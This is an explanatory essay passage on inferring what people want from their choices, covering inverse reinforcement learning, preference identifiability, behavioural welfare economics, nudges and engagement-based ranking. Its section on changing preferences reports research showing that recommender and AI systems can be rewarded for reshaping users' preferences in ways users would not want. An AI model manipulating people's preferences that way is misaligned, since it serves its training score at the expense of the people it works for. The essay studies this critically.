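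If we know what people want, we can sometimes work out what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study that estimated how professional tennis players thought the direction of their serve affected their chance of winning a game. The researchers could do this because they could safely assume that the players wanted to win. Economists more often infer what people want by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This may be reasonable for a commuter who has driven the same roads for years, but it implies that the man with the glass knew about the poison and wanted to die.

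The observer can also be wrong about what the person was able to do. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that if a model leaves out someone's beliefs and constraints, their effects can end up in the estimate of that person's rewards. If Ana isn't playing her guitar because it is at the repair shop, an observer who doesn't know this will conclude that she doesn't much like playing it.

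### How inverse reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Programmers can easily write a reward function for chess that gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Writing one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg is much harder. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, estimates the reward function from the behaviour of people who already do the task.

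1. **Data.** The observer records what situations a person was in, what she could have done and what she did.
2. **A model of how people choose.** This gives the probability of each action if we know the rewards.
3. **Candidate reward functions.** For each candidate, the program uses the model to calculate how likely the recorded choices would be if that candidate were correct.
4. **Output.** The program returns the candidate that makes the record most likely. The observer can then use it to predict or recommend choices in new situations.

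The most common model of choice in this field is the Boltzmann rule:

P(a) ∝ exp(β·r(a))

Here r(a) is the reward of action a, and P(a) is the probability that the person takes it. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how closely her choices follow her rewards. If β is zero, she chooses completely at random, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability that she takes the best action approaches 1 (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). A negative β would describe someone who tends to choose what she likes less.

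Suppose Ana plays the guitar on the two evenings when she doesn't open the app, and β is 1. The table compares four possible values for the difference between her reward from the videos and her reward from the guitar.

| Candidate for r(video) − r(guitar) | Predicted share of video evenings | Chance of Ana's exact ten-evening record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 in 169 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 1 in 149 |
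| 2 | 88% | 1 in 194 |

The best candidate is 1.39. With only two actions, we can also calculate this value directly, because under the rule the ratio of their probabilities is exp(β·(r(video) − r(guitar))). Ana's ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so β·(r(video) − r(guitar)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Most applications involve long sequences of actions and many possible rewards. In the largest application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Their model had 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. The method can be very useful when the observer's assumptions are roughly right, as they may well be for people trying to get somewhere.

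Economists had arrived at the same formula earlier, but they interpret it differently. In their models, Ana always picks the option that is best for her at the time. Her choices look random to us only because we can't see everything that matters to her, such as how tired she is. Computer scientists often treat the randomness as error, or as a taste for variety. If the economists are right, Ana was right to play the guitar on two evenings. If those choices were errors, she would have been better off with the videos. We can't tell from the data which account is correct, because the formula gives the same probabilities in both cases.

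### Three readings of the same evenings

The figure of 1.39 depends on the assumption that β is 1. Other assumptions give different preferences and fit Ana's record equally well.

| Assumption about Ana | r(video) − r(guitar) | What she prefers | Predicted share of video evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| She tends to choose what she prefers (β = 1) | 1.39 | Video | 80% |
| She tends to choose what she does not prefer (β = −1) | −1.39 | Guitar | 80% |
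| She tends to choose what she prefers, but habit adds 2 to the video (β = 1) | −0.61 | Guitar | 80% |

In the last row, the habit bonus affects what Ana does but isn't part of what she wants. The observed 1.39 is then the sum of her preference and the bonus, so her preference is 1.39 − 2 = −0.61. Watching her for longer won't show which row is right, because all three fit 800 video evenings in 1,000 just as well as they fit eight in ten.

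A good fit is easy to get. Rawat and Rust point out that we can set the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This gives Ana a reward of ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for the videos and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for the guitar. These rewards fit her behaviour perfectly, but they only redescribe it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any behaviour that gives every action some chance fits some reward function, which need not be the person's own.

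Behaviour is also ambiguous when actions have later consequences. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), we can't infer from behaviour how reward is spread over the steps towards a goal, even if we know the person's choice rule, discount factor and surroundings. Suppose one candidate reward function rewards Ana only for playing the guitar. Another also gives her 3 points for taking it out of its case and deducts 3 when she puts it back. If we ignore discounting, the extra points cancel over an evening, so both candidates predict the same behaviour. But if a flatmate starts putting the guitar away for her, the second candidate predicts that Ana will repeatedly take it out to collect the points. An assistant that had learned the second candidate would therefore do well until the flatmate started putting the guitar away.

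### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Preferring the simplest explanation of a woman's behaviour doesn't let us rule out that she does the opposite of what she wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an account of a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns her rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. Even if an observer knew exactly what she would do in every situation, every possible reward function would fit her behaviour when combined with a suitable planner.

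Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three useless accounts of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any account can be. She might want nothing and just behave as she does, she might want to do exactly what she does and do it perfectly, or she might dislike everything she does and be perfectly bad at avoiding it. Each account requires little more than a description of her behaviour, which any other account must also contain.

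Even by choosing the simplest account of a person's behaviour, we can't determine whether she likes or dislikes what she does. We can take a sensible account of Ana, reverse all her rewards, and also reverse her planner so that she pursues the opposite of what she is rewarded for. The new account predicts exactly the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer. The rows with β = 1 and β = −1 in the table above are a small example.

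The reversal result has been proved for programs written in a reasonable language, meaning one in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex than the three useless ones. They argue that a sensible account must include a lot of detail about human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. The conjecture seems plausible, though some biases may have simple common causes. But even if it were false, the reversal result would leave the observer unable to tell what the person prefers.

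People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that we can never know what other people want. They argue that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour to make these judgements, and that they can't have got these assumptions from observation alone. Mises's historian makes such an assumption when he supposes that Henry VIII's mind worked broadly like his own.

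### How wrong the model of the person can be

If we have to assume something about how Ana chooses, we need to know how accurate the assumption must be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the standard models of choice. Suppose Ana's β is 2 but the observer assumes it is 1. He will put the difference between videos and guitar at 1.39 when it is really 0.69, but he will be right that she prefers the videos. Skalse and Abate proved that if an observer uses the Boltzmann rule and wants to rank all her possible courses of action correctly, the only mistake he can safely make about her is to assume the wrong positive value for β.

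An observer who only wants to find the best course of action can tolerate more mistakes by the person he is watching. He will still find it as long as that person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. This is a mild condition for someone driving to work, but it is in dispute for Ana, because if her habit is strong enough, the action she takes most often is not the best one.

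The observer also has to be right about how people weigh the future. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay. But people tend to give extra weight to what they can have immediately, so Ana may sincerely plan at noon to practise and then open the app at nine. Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to a badly wrong reward function.

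These worst-case results show that an observer can go badly wrong, but not how often. One of them, about small errors in the observed behaviour, depends on people being almost indifferent between everything, which Skalse and Abate themselves think is unlikely. They also cite a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong models of human choice can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. So modelling people better is worthwhile, even though no model will be exactly right.

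People can also misjudge how their own choices turned out. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly picks among several options and learns from the results, but sometimes misperceives them. Suppose Ana's practice goes well on 60% of the evenings she tries it and the videos on 40%, but she notices only half of her good evenings. She will then see success rates of 30% and 20%. Someone who started with the same beliefs, perceived every result correctly and had true rates of 30% and 20% would behave in exactly the same way. In simulations, the researchers' classifiers did no better than chance at telling such users apart.

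Biechy and colleagues found a way to detect a different error, confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results from an option they already think is good. The observer makes the favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives it up, while a biased one keeps going back. In the simulations, detecting the bias took 16 rounds when the observer could dictate the user's choices and 27 otherwise.

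They don't recommend trying this on real people. They say that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes. They also leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching. Their simulated users are much simpler than Ana, who may have habits, moods and changing goals as well as a bias.

### Adding assumptions and evidence

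One way to make progress is to assume something about human error. Few people would object to assuming that β is positive, which rules out the reading on which Ana tends to choose what she doesn't prefer. To infer her preference, we still need the size of the habit bonus. She prefers the videos if the bonus is below 1.39 and the guitar if it is above.

Experiments can help to estimate such a number. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would spend 31% less time on social media if they had no self-control problems. If the same reduction applied to Ana's evenings, she would open the app on about 5.5 evenings out of ten. Her preference for the videos would then be ln(0.552/0.448) ≈ 0.21, and the habit bonus about 1.18. She would still prefer the videos, but only slightly. The calculation is rough, because the 31% figure is an average for time spent on social media and relies on the researchers'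 model of self-control. But it shows how evidence from outside Ana's record can help us interpret it.

Researchers have built specific human errors into their models, including short-sighted planning and a bias towards the present. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that any such list depends on what psychologists happen to have discovered so far. They would rather derive the errors from the idea that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. Others have tried to learn people's errors and rewards together from data, but this brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem unless the researchers restrict what the errors can be. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that earlier models of human error assume a person's behaviour stays fixed, whereas people often improve at a task while someone is observing them.

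The observer can also use more than one kind of evidence. Ana's remark that she wants to practise the guitar supports the habit reading. To use it, we have to assume that people are usually fairly honest about what they want, but most of us would accept this more readily than a precise figure for her habits.

Words and choices can each be more informative, depending on the person. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. About half communicated their preferences to the agent better through their choices, a quarter did better with their instructions, and for the remaining quarter it made no difference. This gives some support to Rothbard's distrust of questionnaires, but not to his rule that economists should ignore what people say. Using lotteries probably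 favoured choices, since few people can describe their attitude to risk precisely.

A system can instead look for the motives behind many different actions. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to connect observations of people's computer use and suggest what motivated those people. For example, a student who asks a chatbot to do her homework may love the subject but have too many other commitments. On a scale from −3 to 3, the method's conclusions scored higher than an existing method's for depth (1.17 compared with −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 compared with 1.72).

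Zhao and colleagues say that they gained depth without sacrificing accuracy, but average accuracy did fall. That is expected, because a claim about why someone did something can be wrong in more ways than a claim about what they did. In a second test, with 12 participants, an agent that used these conclusions addressed people's underlying needs better and was just as useful for the task. The method resembles what Mises called thymology, with a language model supplying the assumptions about how people's minds work.

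Changing the person's circumstances gives another kind of evidence. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can recover someone's rewards, up to a constant, by watching her in two sufficiently different environments. This would solve the problem of the extra points for taking the guitar out of its case. But the proof assumes that the observer knows how she chooses. If he doesn't, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies however many environments he sees her in.

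When the evidence doesn't settle what a person prefers, an assistant can take several possible readings into account. Suppose it considers only two, that Ana prefers the videos by 1.39 and that she prefers the guitar by 0.61 (the habit reading). If it suggests the guitar and she follows the suggestion, she either loses 1.39 or gains 0.61. On average she gains only if the probability of the habit reading is above 1.39/(1.39 + 0.61), or about 69%. The assistant doesn't have to decide which reading is true, but it does have to estimate how likely each one is, and it can't infer that from Ana's record either.

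*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI systems. It examines what a system might do in a new situation under every picture of the world compatible with its behaviour so far. Some predictions hold for all of these pictures. Rawat and Rust likewise report that some questions about people's behaviour have the same answer whichever reward function is correct. Assistance games also keep several candidate reward functions, since the machine acts for a person while remaining uncertain about which one is hers.

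### When the observer changes the preferences

So far we have assumed that Ana has a settled preference and that the observer only has to find it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that this assumption is wrong about people in general. They describe preferences as layered, from immediate wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values, and these layers can conflict. Ana's wish to watch videos and her wish to be someone who plays the guitar would belong to different layers, so it may be a mistake to try to express the difference between them as a single number.

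Kanwal and Tran also collect evidence that people form preferences partly as they choose. After a choice, people often place more value on the option they took and less on the one they rejected, especially if their initial preference was weak. They also judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although both figures give the same information. An assistant that asks Ana whether she would like videos or the guitar may therefore affect the answer it is trying to learn.

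A recommender system has far more opportunity to do this than a single question does. Suppose an evening of guitar is now worth 3 to Ana and an evening of videos 2. After a month of well-chosen recommendations, the videos are worth 5 to her and the guitar 1. If the designers score the system by the preferences Ana has on each evening, it does best by changing her preferences, because 5 is more than 3. If they score it by the preferences she started with, it does best by suggesting the guitar. Comparing the 5 with the 3 also assumes that Ana's values before and after the month are measured in the same unit, which is as hard to justify as a shared unit for Ana and Ben.

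Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Their models let a person's reward function change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. They showed that training methods which ignore such changes can reward a system for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want. They also compared eight definitions of what the system should aim for. Each either allowed too much unwanted influence or made the system too cautious.

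Forbidding the system to influence people's preferences would also rule out the kind of influence a good guitar teacher has. Kanwal and Tran propose that designers instead govern how those preferences develop. Under their "constructive alignment", changes should be coherent, rest on good information and stay within limits that prevent manipulation, and the person should endorse them on reflection. These conditions are sensible, but somebody has to judge whether a given change meets them. Endorsement is a particularly awkward test, because a system that can change what Ana wants may also be able to change what she approves of.

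### Rothbard's objection to combining choices

Rothbard would have rejected the calculation about Ana. To get 1.39, we assumed that one fixed reward function produced her choices on all ten evenings. He rejected the same assumption of constancy when Samuelson made it. In Rothbard's view, Ana ranked the videos higher on eight evenings and the guitar higher on two, and there is no underlying preference of 1.39.

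He was right that the choices themselves don't support the assumption. The research on changing preferences also strengthens his objection more than he could have known, since he was mostly thinking of people who change their minds for reasons of their own. But the economists' version of the Boltzmann rule already allows for part of his point, because Ana's ranking can vary from evening to evening as long as the variation has a stable pattern. An observer can partly check this, for example by seeing whether the pattern from January still predicts her choices in June.

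Demonstrated preference avoids most of the difficulties with inference because it doesn't try to separate Ana's habits or false beliefs from what she wants. Even the man with the poison demonstrates a preference for drinking what is in the glass. Someone who has to suggest something for tomorrow evening needs a stronger assumption than Rothbard allows, and the best he can do is state it openly and look for evidence against it.

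Checking predictions against later behaviour is less reliable when the observer can influence that behaviour. If a video app predicts Ana's choices better every month, its designers may have learned more about what she likes, or the app may have made her tastes more predictable. To find out which, they would need to estimate what she would have chosen without the app's recommendations, for example by switching them off for some users at random.

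## From a preference to a person's good

An observer who knows that Ana prefers videos to the guitar tonight still has to decide whether the videos would do her good. Economists usually treat people's preferences as a guide to their welfare. *Repudiated Preferences* (Barnes, 2024) describes two ways to justify this, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman distinguishes. One is a desire theory, on which welfare consists in getting what one prefers. The other is that preferences are good evidence of what benefits people, because people generally know a lot about themselves and care how their own lives go. Even a hedonist can accept preferences as evidence, but then has to ask when that evidence is misleading.

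### Where preferences and welfare come apart

False beliefs are the simplest case. Barnes imagines someone who prefers blueberry pancakes to buttermilk because she doesn't know that she is fatally allergic to blueberries. We can say that the blueberry pancakes are bad for her without questioning her values, since she would much rather stay alive than have her favourite breakfast. In the same way, we can correct Ana's false belief that the neighbours can hear her guitar. Even Mises would have allowed this, because she is mistaken only about means.

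Weak self-control is harder to deal with, because the person may know all the facts. Barnes describes throwing away a pack of cigarettes and then buying another. To say that the new pack makes a smoker worse off, we have to side with the preference that made her throw the old one away. Most people would, but we can't justify that from the two actions alone. The same goes for Ana's plan at noon and her choice at nine.

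People's preferences also depend on how the options are presented. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Other students received the mug and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It is hard to think of a good reason for such a large difference, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

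People can also come to want less because they have never had much. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the fox has stopped wanting them, a simple desire theory implies that he loses nothing by going without. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately learning to want what one can have, because the fox's preference changes without his noticing.

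Amartya Sen applied a similar argument to poverty. He cited a survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen thought the widows had got used to poor health and no longer considered it worth mentioning. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in a desert region of India who showed no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme taught them they could expect better. She concluded that, whatever people say they want, we should judge their lives partly by what they are able to do and be, using a list that includes bodily health and education.

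An outsider can easily misdiagnose these "adaptive preferences". A woman who says she doesn't want a job may know exactly what she is missing, but also know that her husband would beat her for taking one. Her preference reflects bad options, and the remedy is to improve them. Adaptation can also do people good, as when someone who can no longer run takes up swimming and comes to love it. The observer needs to know how the preference arose and, if possible, what the person chooses when she has better options. If Ana gave up on music as a child because her family couldn't afford lessons, her lack of interest in lessons now is only weak evidence that she wouldn't benefit from them.

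### Correcting for mistakes

Behavioural welfare economics tries to judge what makes people better off when they don't choose as rationally as economics textbooks assume. Its most common method is to recover people's true preferences, meaning those they would have with full information, clear reasoning and self-control. Hausman calls this "preference purification". The economist looks for choices that conflict with each other, identifies the mistake behind them, and works out what the person would have chosen without it. By this standard, a policy is good for people if it gives them more of what they would have chosen.

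Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, used this approach to defend "nudges", which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented while leaving all of them available. In their best-known example, customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The manager can't just defer to their preferences, because those depend on where she puts the food. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should arrange it to make customers better off by the customers' own judgment.

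This standard requires customers to have true preferences. Hands (2021) explains in *Libertarian Paternalism* that these must rank all the options consistently, stay the same for as long as the policy lasts and not depend on context. People also can't be making them up as they choose. The evidence that people form preferences partly by choosing suggests that many of their preferences don't meet these conditions.

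Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification assumes an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell. On this view, a fully rational chooser inside Ana already knows what she wants, and her moods and habits only get in the way. Nobody has explained the psychology of this inner chooser or shown that it exists. A cafeteria customer could have perfect information, flawless logic and complete self-control, and still find cake more tempting when it is in front of him. He can work out how many calories it contains, but he can't work out by reasoning how much he ought to like it. Even if we removed all his errors, he might still want cake one day and fruit the next, depending on the display.

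This objection is serious for matters of taste, but not for choices between different prices for the same thing. Infante and colleagues give the example of households that fail to choose the cheapest supplier of identical electricity because the tariffs are complicated. They accept that economists can reasonably call this a mistake, since almost everyone would rather pay less. We have no such standard for choosing between an apple and a Mars bar.

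*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without the inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. If Ana wants to play in a band, is proud of her playing and resents her evenings on the phone, her preference for the app conflicts with her other attitudes. But she could make her attitudes consistent by giving up on the band, so we would still need a reason to keep one attitude and drop another.

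### Judging welfare without true preferences

The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offered an alternative in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) that doesn't try to explain inconsistent choices. In its simplest version, option A is better for a person than option B if she never chooses B when both are available, whatever the circumstances. A student might behave like the median chooser in one version of the mug experiment and like the median seller in the other.

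| Sum offered instead of the mug | When choosing | When selling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | The mug is better for her |
| $5 | Takes the money | Keeps the mug | No verdict |
| $9 | Takes the money | Sells the mug | The money is better for her |

The method is cautious and doesn't require an inner chooser, but it gives no answer when choices conflict, which is often when we need one. If Ana chooses the guitar at noon and the app at nine, this rule ranks neither as better for her. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to leave out choices made under suspect conditions, such as when the person misunderstood the options. This would exclude Ana's choice on an evening when she wrongly thought the neighbours could hear her. But at nine she usually understands what the app is, so to exclude that choice we would again have to decide which of her choices to trust.

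*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement between these methods to two principles. The first is consumer sovereignty, the principle that a person's choices determine what is good for her. The second is that what is good for her doesn't change with the context. If her choices change with the context, economists have to give up one of the two principles.

Robert Sugden, one of the economists who criticised the inner rational agent, proposes in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that economists stop measuring welfare by preferences and instead value people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want. If Ana can choose between videos and the guitar, and gains the theatre as a third option, she has more opportunity. We can say this without knowing which she will pick, or whether she would pick the same thing tomorrow. Sugden addresses his recommendations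 to people deciding what arrangements to live under together, rather than to a benevolent planner. He thinks they have good reason to want markets, where people can make any exchange that both sides agree to.

Sugden's criterion fits people who expect to change their minds and don't want anyone to hold it against them. It works less well for people who want fewer options. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment would on average pay to keep the tool that limited their app use. As Sugden could point out, the tool gives Ana an extra opportunity on the day she sets a limit, but the limit works by removing an option the next evening, when she has less opportunity by his criterion. The criterion also doesn't rank a set containing only videos and the theatre against one containing only the guitar and the theatre, or determine which of Ana's options an assistant should mention first.

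### Seven things a planner would need to know

Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners couldn't run an economy well because they lacked knowledge scattered among millions of people, such as what a particular factory could produce at short notice. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, Rizzo and Whitman (2009) applied this argument to policies that try to correct people's mistakes. They accept for the sake of argument that the biases found by behavioural economists are real, and ask whether policymakers could know enough to help. *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2021) lists seven kinds of knowledge policymakers would need. To help Ana, a planner would have to know the following.

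1. What she truly prefers. If she is sometimes patient and sometimes impatient, her inconsistency doesn't reveal which is right. The more patient choice is not always better, since some people regret having put off too many pleasures.
2. How large her bias is. The earlier rough calculation put the pull of Ana's habit at 1.18. A delay before the app opens, annoying enough to subtract 1.18, would cancel the habit and bring her down from eight evenings in ten to 5.5. A delay that subtracts 2 would bring her down to 3.5, and she would miss evenings of video that she really wants.
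3. What she and her friends already do about it. Rizzo and Whitman point out that someone who eats dessert only at weekends may look as if she keeps breaking her diet when she is following it. Ana may likewise have decided to practise two evenings in ten, in which case she is keeping to her plan.
4. How she would compensate. Rizzo and Whitman say there is no reliable evidence that people who drink fewer sugary drinks lose weight, possibly because they get the calories elsewhere. If something blocks the video app, Ana may scroll through another one.
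5. How outside help would affect her self-control later. If the phone always stops her, she may get worse at stopping herself.
6. How her biases interact. Ana may be impatient but also overestimate how quickly she will improve at the guitar. Her optimism gets her to practise, so if someone corrects it and leaves her impatience alone, she may give up.
7. How she differs from other people. In one study that Rizzo and Whitman cite, 29% of participants gave too much weight to the present in decisions about money, while 37% gave too much weight to the future. Suppose Ben also opens the app on eight evenings out of ten, but simply because he likes it. The delay that corrects Ana's habit would bring him down to 5.5 evenings as well, and he would be worse off.

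The differences between people are much better documented than the effect on self-control. For that effect, Rizzo and Whitman cite a 2007 study in which people who practised self-control for two weeks then did better at it in an unrelated area. The study comes from research that treats self-control as a limited resource. When 23 laboratories tried to replicate another main finding from that research, in a 2016 study, they found almost no effect. The differences between people matter most for taxes and bans, which apply to everyone alike.

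A planner can also do some good without precise knowledge. If Ana's bias really is 1.18 and we ignore the nuisance of waiting, any delay that subtracts less than twice that amount brings her closer to her target, on the scale used here, than no delay would. But the planner has to know that she has the bias, because even a very short delay wouldn't benefit Ben. Rizzo and Whitman themselves say that more coercive policies require more knowledge. A suggestion that Ana and Ben can both ignore requires much less knowledge than a ban, because Ben can carry on watching.

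### Can experiments supply the missing knowledge?

Sunstein (2021), in *Hayekian behavioral economics*, argues that people sometimes make their lives go worse "by their own lights", and that we can find out when by studying choices under better conditions. He suggests asking what people choose when irrelevant features of the presentation don't affect them, when they are well informed, when they choose actively rather than accept a default, when they are free of particular biases, and when they pay attention to everything that matters. He says researchers can answer all these questions empirically.

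For Ana, we could move the app off her home screen, turn off autoplay, and tell her the neighbours can't hear the guitar. We could also show her how many hours of video she watched last month, and ask her at noon to choose what to do that evening. If she chose the guitar under all these conditions, we would have a reason to suggest it that doesn't depend on our own taste for music.

Rizzo and Whitman reply that researchers need to know a lot about people's preferences before they can identify the better conditions. Employees who join a pension scheme because it is the default may be sensibly treating the default as advice. People who know more about finance also tend to earn more, so they may save because they can afford to. A poorer worker might choose not to save even if she knew as much. Removing one bias can also leave others in place. If we ask Ana at noon, the app isn't tempting her,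 but she may be too optimistic about how much energy she will have after work.

The two sides' main example is fuel-efficient cars. The US government projected that one set of fuel economy rules would bring benefits of $633 billion over 15 years, and 84% of this was money drivers would save on fuel. If drivers already weigh fuel costs as they want to, the rules force them to give up something they value more, such as a faster or roomier car. Much of the case for the rules therefore depends on whether buyers mistakenly give fuel costs too little weight.

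In a 2019 study, Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel tested one possible mistake by giving car buyers clear information about fuel costs and a quiz to make sure they understood it. This had no significant effect on what people bought. Another 2019 study, by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, looked at buyers' behavior when incorrect official fuel ratings for some cars were corrected. Buyers behaved as if a dollar of future fuel savings was worth only 15 to 38 cents. Sugden (2023), in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?*, answered that buyers may have relied on their own experience or distrusted official ratings, which would have been reasonable after such an error.

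In *‘Come on, man!’ On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2021) calls this kind of reply an "explainawaytion", borrowing a word for theories that make any behaviour look rational. He insists that some cases are easy. Someone who buys an apple thinking it is an orange has made a mistake, and so has someone who buys a car because he believes it has safety features that it lacks. But he doesn't dispute the charge that he hadn't addressed Rizzo and Whitman's knowledge problems, and says that this wasn't his purpose. He also wouldn't treat even well-informed choices as final, because he thinks welfare is what matters in the end.

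Experiments like these can rule out a particular mistake. Allcott and Knittel's results make it unlikely that a lack of information explains what their participants bought. But they can't show that the participants made no other errors, as the true-preferences standard would require. Someone who only wants to fix a known mistake, such as Ana's belief about the neighbours, doesn't need to meet that standard.

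### Hausman on the Austrian case

Hausman assesses Mises and Rothbard in a chapter of *Contemporary Methods and Austrian Economics*, edited by D’Amico and Martin (2022). He rejects their claim that we can't intelligibly call a choice mistaken. In some experiments, people choose one gamble over another and then offer to pay more for the one they rejected. If we accept their other behaviour as evidence that they want more money rather than less, we can see that they have made a mistake. He also notes that many employees save for retirement only if saving is the default, although the default doesn't affect whether saving is good for them.

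Hausman nevertheless thinks the Austrians have established a strong presumption against coercive paternalism. Showing that people choose badly doesn't show that legislators would choose better for them, and people who never make bad choices can't learn from them. But he sees no justification for condemning it altogether. Laws requiring seat belts, for example, have achieved their purpose without any noticeable effect on economic growth. His view seems fair, and it is much weaker than Mises's claim that nobody is qualified to judge another person's happiness.

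Hausman is equally sceptical about basing policy on true preferences. In a passage that Hands quotes, he says that economists who want cafeterias to put the cake at the back have little evidence about what customers would prefer without their biases. He says these economists assume that customers really prefer fruit because they themselves believe it is better for almost everyone. Hands concludes that if governments are paternalistic at all, they should openly aim at longer and healthier lives, using the best scientific evidence of what harms people. That would be more honest than calling the planner's judgement the customer's own, but governments could no longer claim to judge people by their own standards.

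### What users do and what they say they want

Online platforms have detailed records of people's choices, and many rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply or keep watching. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users have an impulsive and a deliberate side, and a change that raises engagement can be good or bad for them. Suppose the platform in the earlier example, where Ana watched nine more videos than she wanted, tries two changes.

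| Version of the app | Items she wants | Extra items on impulse | Session length | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 | 19 | 10 × 2 − 19 = 1 |
| More interesting videos | 15 | 9 | 24 | 15 × 2 − 24 = 6 |
| Videos that are harder to stop watching | 10 | 14 | 24 | 10 × 2 − 24 = −4 |

A platform that tested both changes would see the same increase in viewing from each, even if it ran the experiment perfectly and cared only about Ana's welfare. It needs other evidence to tell the changes apart, and the obvious way to get it is to ask her.

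*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compares tweets selected by Twitter's ranking algorithm with the latest tweets from accounts that users followed (the chronological feed). In February 2023, 806 participants said how each tweet from their own two feeds made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, they liked the algorithm's selection slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Of the algorithm's political tweets, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed.

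These differences are modest, and the ranking system has changed since then. The audit shows that a method that serves people tolerably well on average can do badly with one kind of content, but it doesn't show that ranking by engagement makes users worse off overall.

In a more recent experiment, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Showing people fewer posts that expressed hostility towards the other party made them feel about 2 points warmer towards it on a 100-point scale, and showing them more such posts had the opposite effect. Ranking can therefore change how people feel as well as what they click on. The experiment doesn't show whether it is good for a Democrat to feel slightly warmer towards Republicans.

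Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it risked showing people mostly views from their own side. Some users may prefer that, but it may leave some worse off. People's stated preferences are therefore no more certain than their clicks to match what is good for them.

People's answers depend on context too. Infante and colleagues mention research showing that people judging their satisfaction with life give too much weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about. Rothbard's doubts about questionnaires also apply here. But Ana can report things her viewing record doesn't contain, such as regret, or a wish for something the app doesn't offer. If the record and her answer disagree, an observer shouldn't assume either one gives her true preference. He can check whether she gives the same answer on different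 days, and whether she has given up anything for what she says she wants.

Barnes suggests paying particular attention to what people do to change their own habits. If Ana deletes the app on Sunday, she is rejecting a preference she still has, which Barnes calls a "repudiated preference". Deleting the app is good evidence that Ana thinks the videos are a mistake, even if she reinstalls it on Tuesday. But it doesn't show that she wants to play the guitar, since she may only want more sleep. Barnes compares this to smokers who switch to vaping, regret it because they now take in more nicotine, and still don't want to go back to cigarettes.

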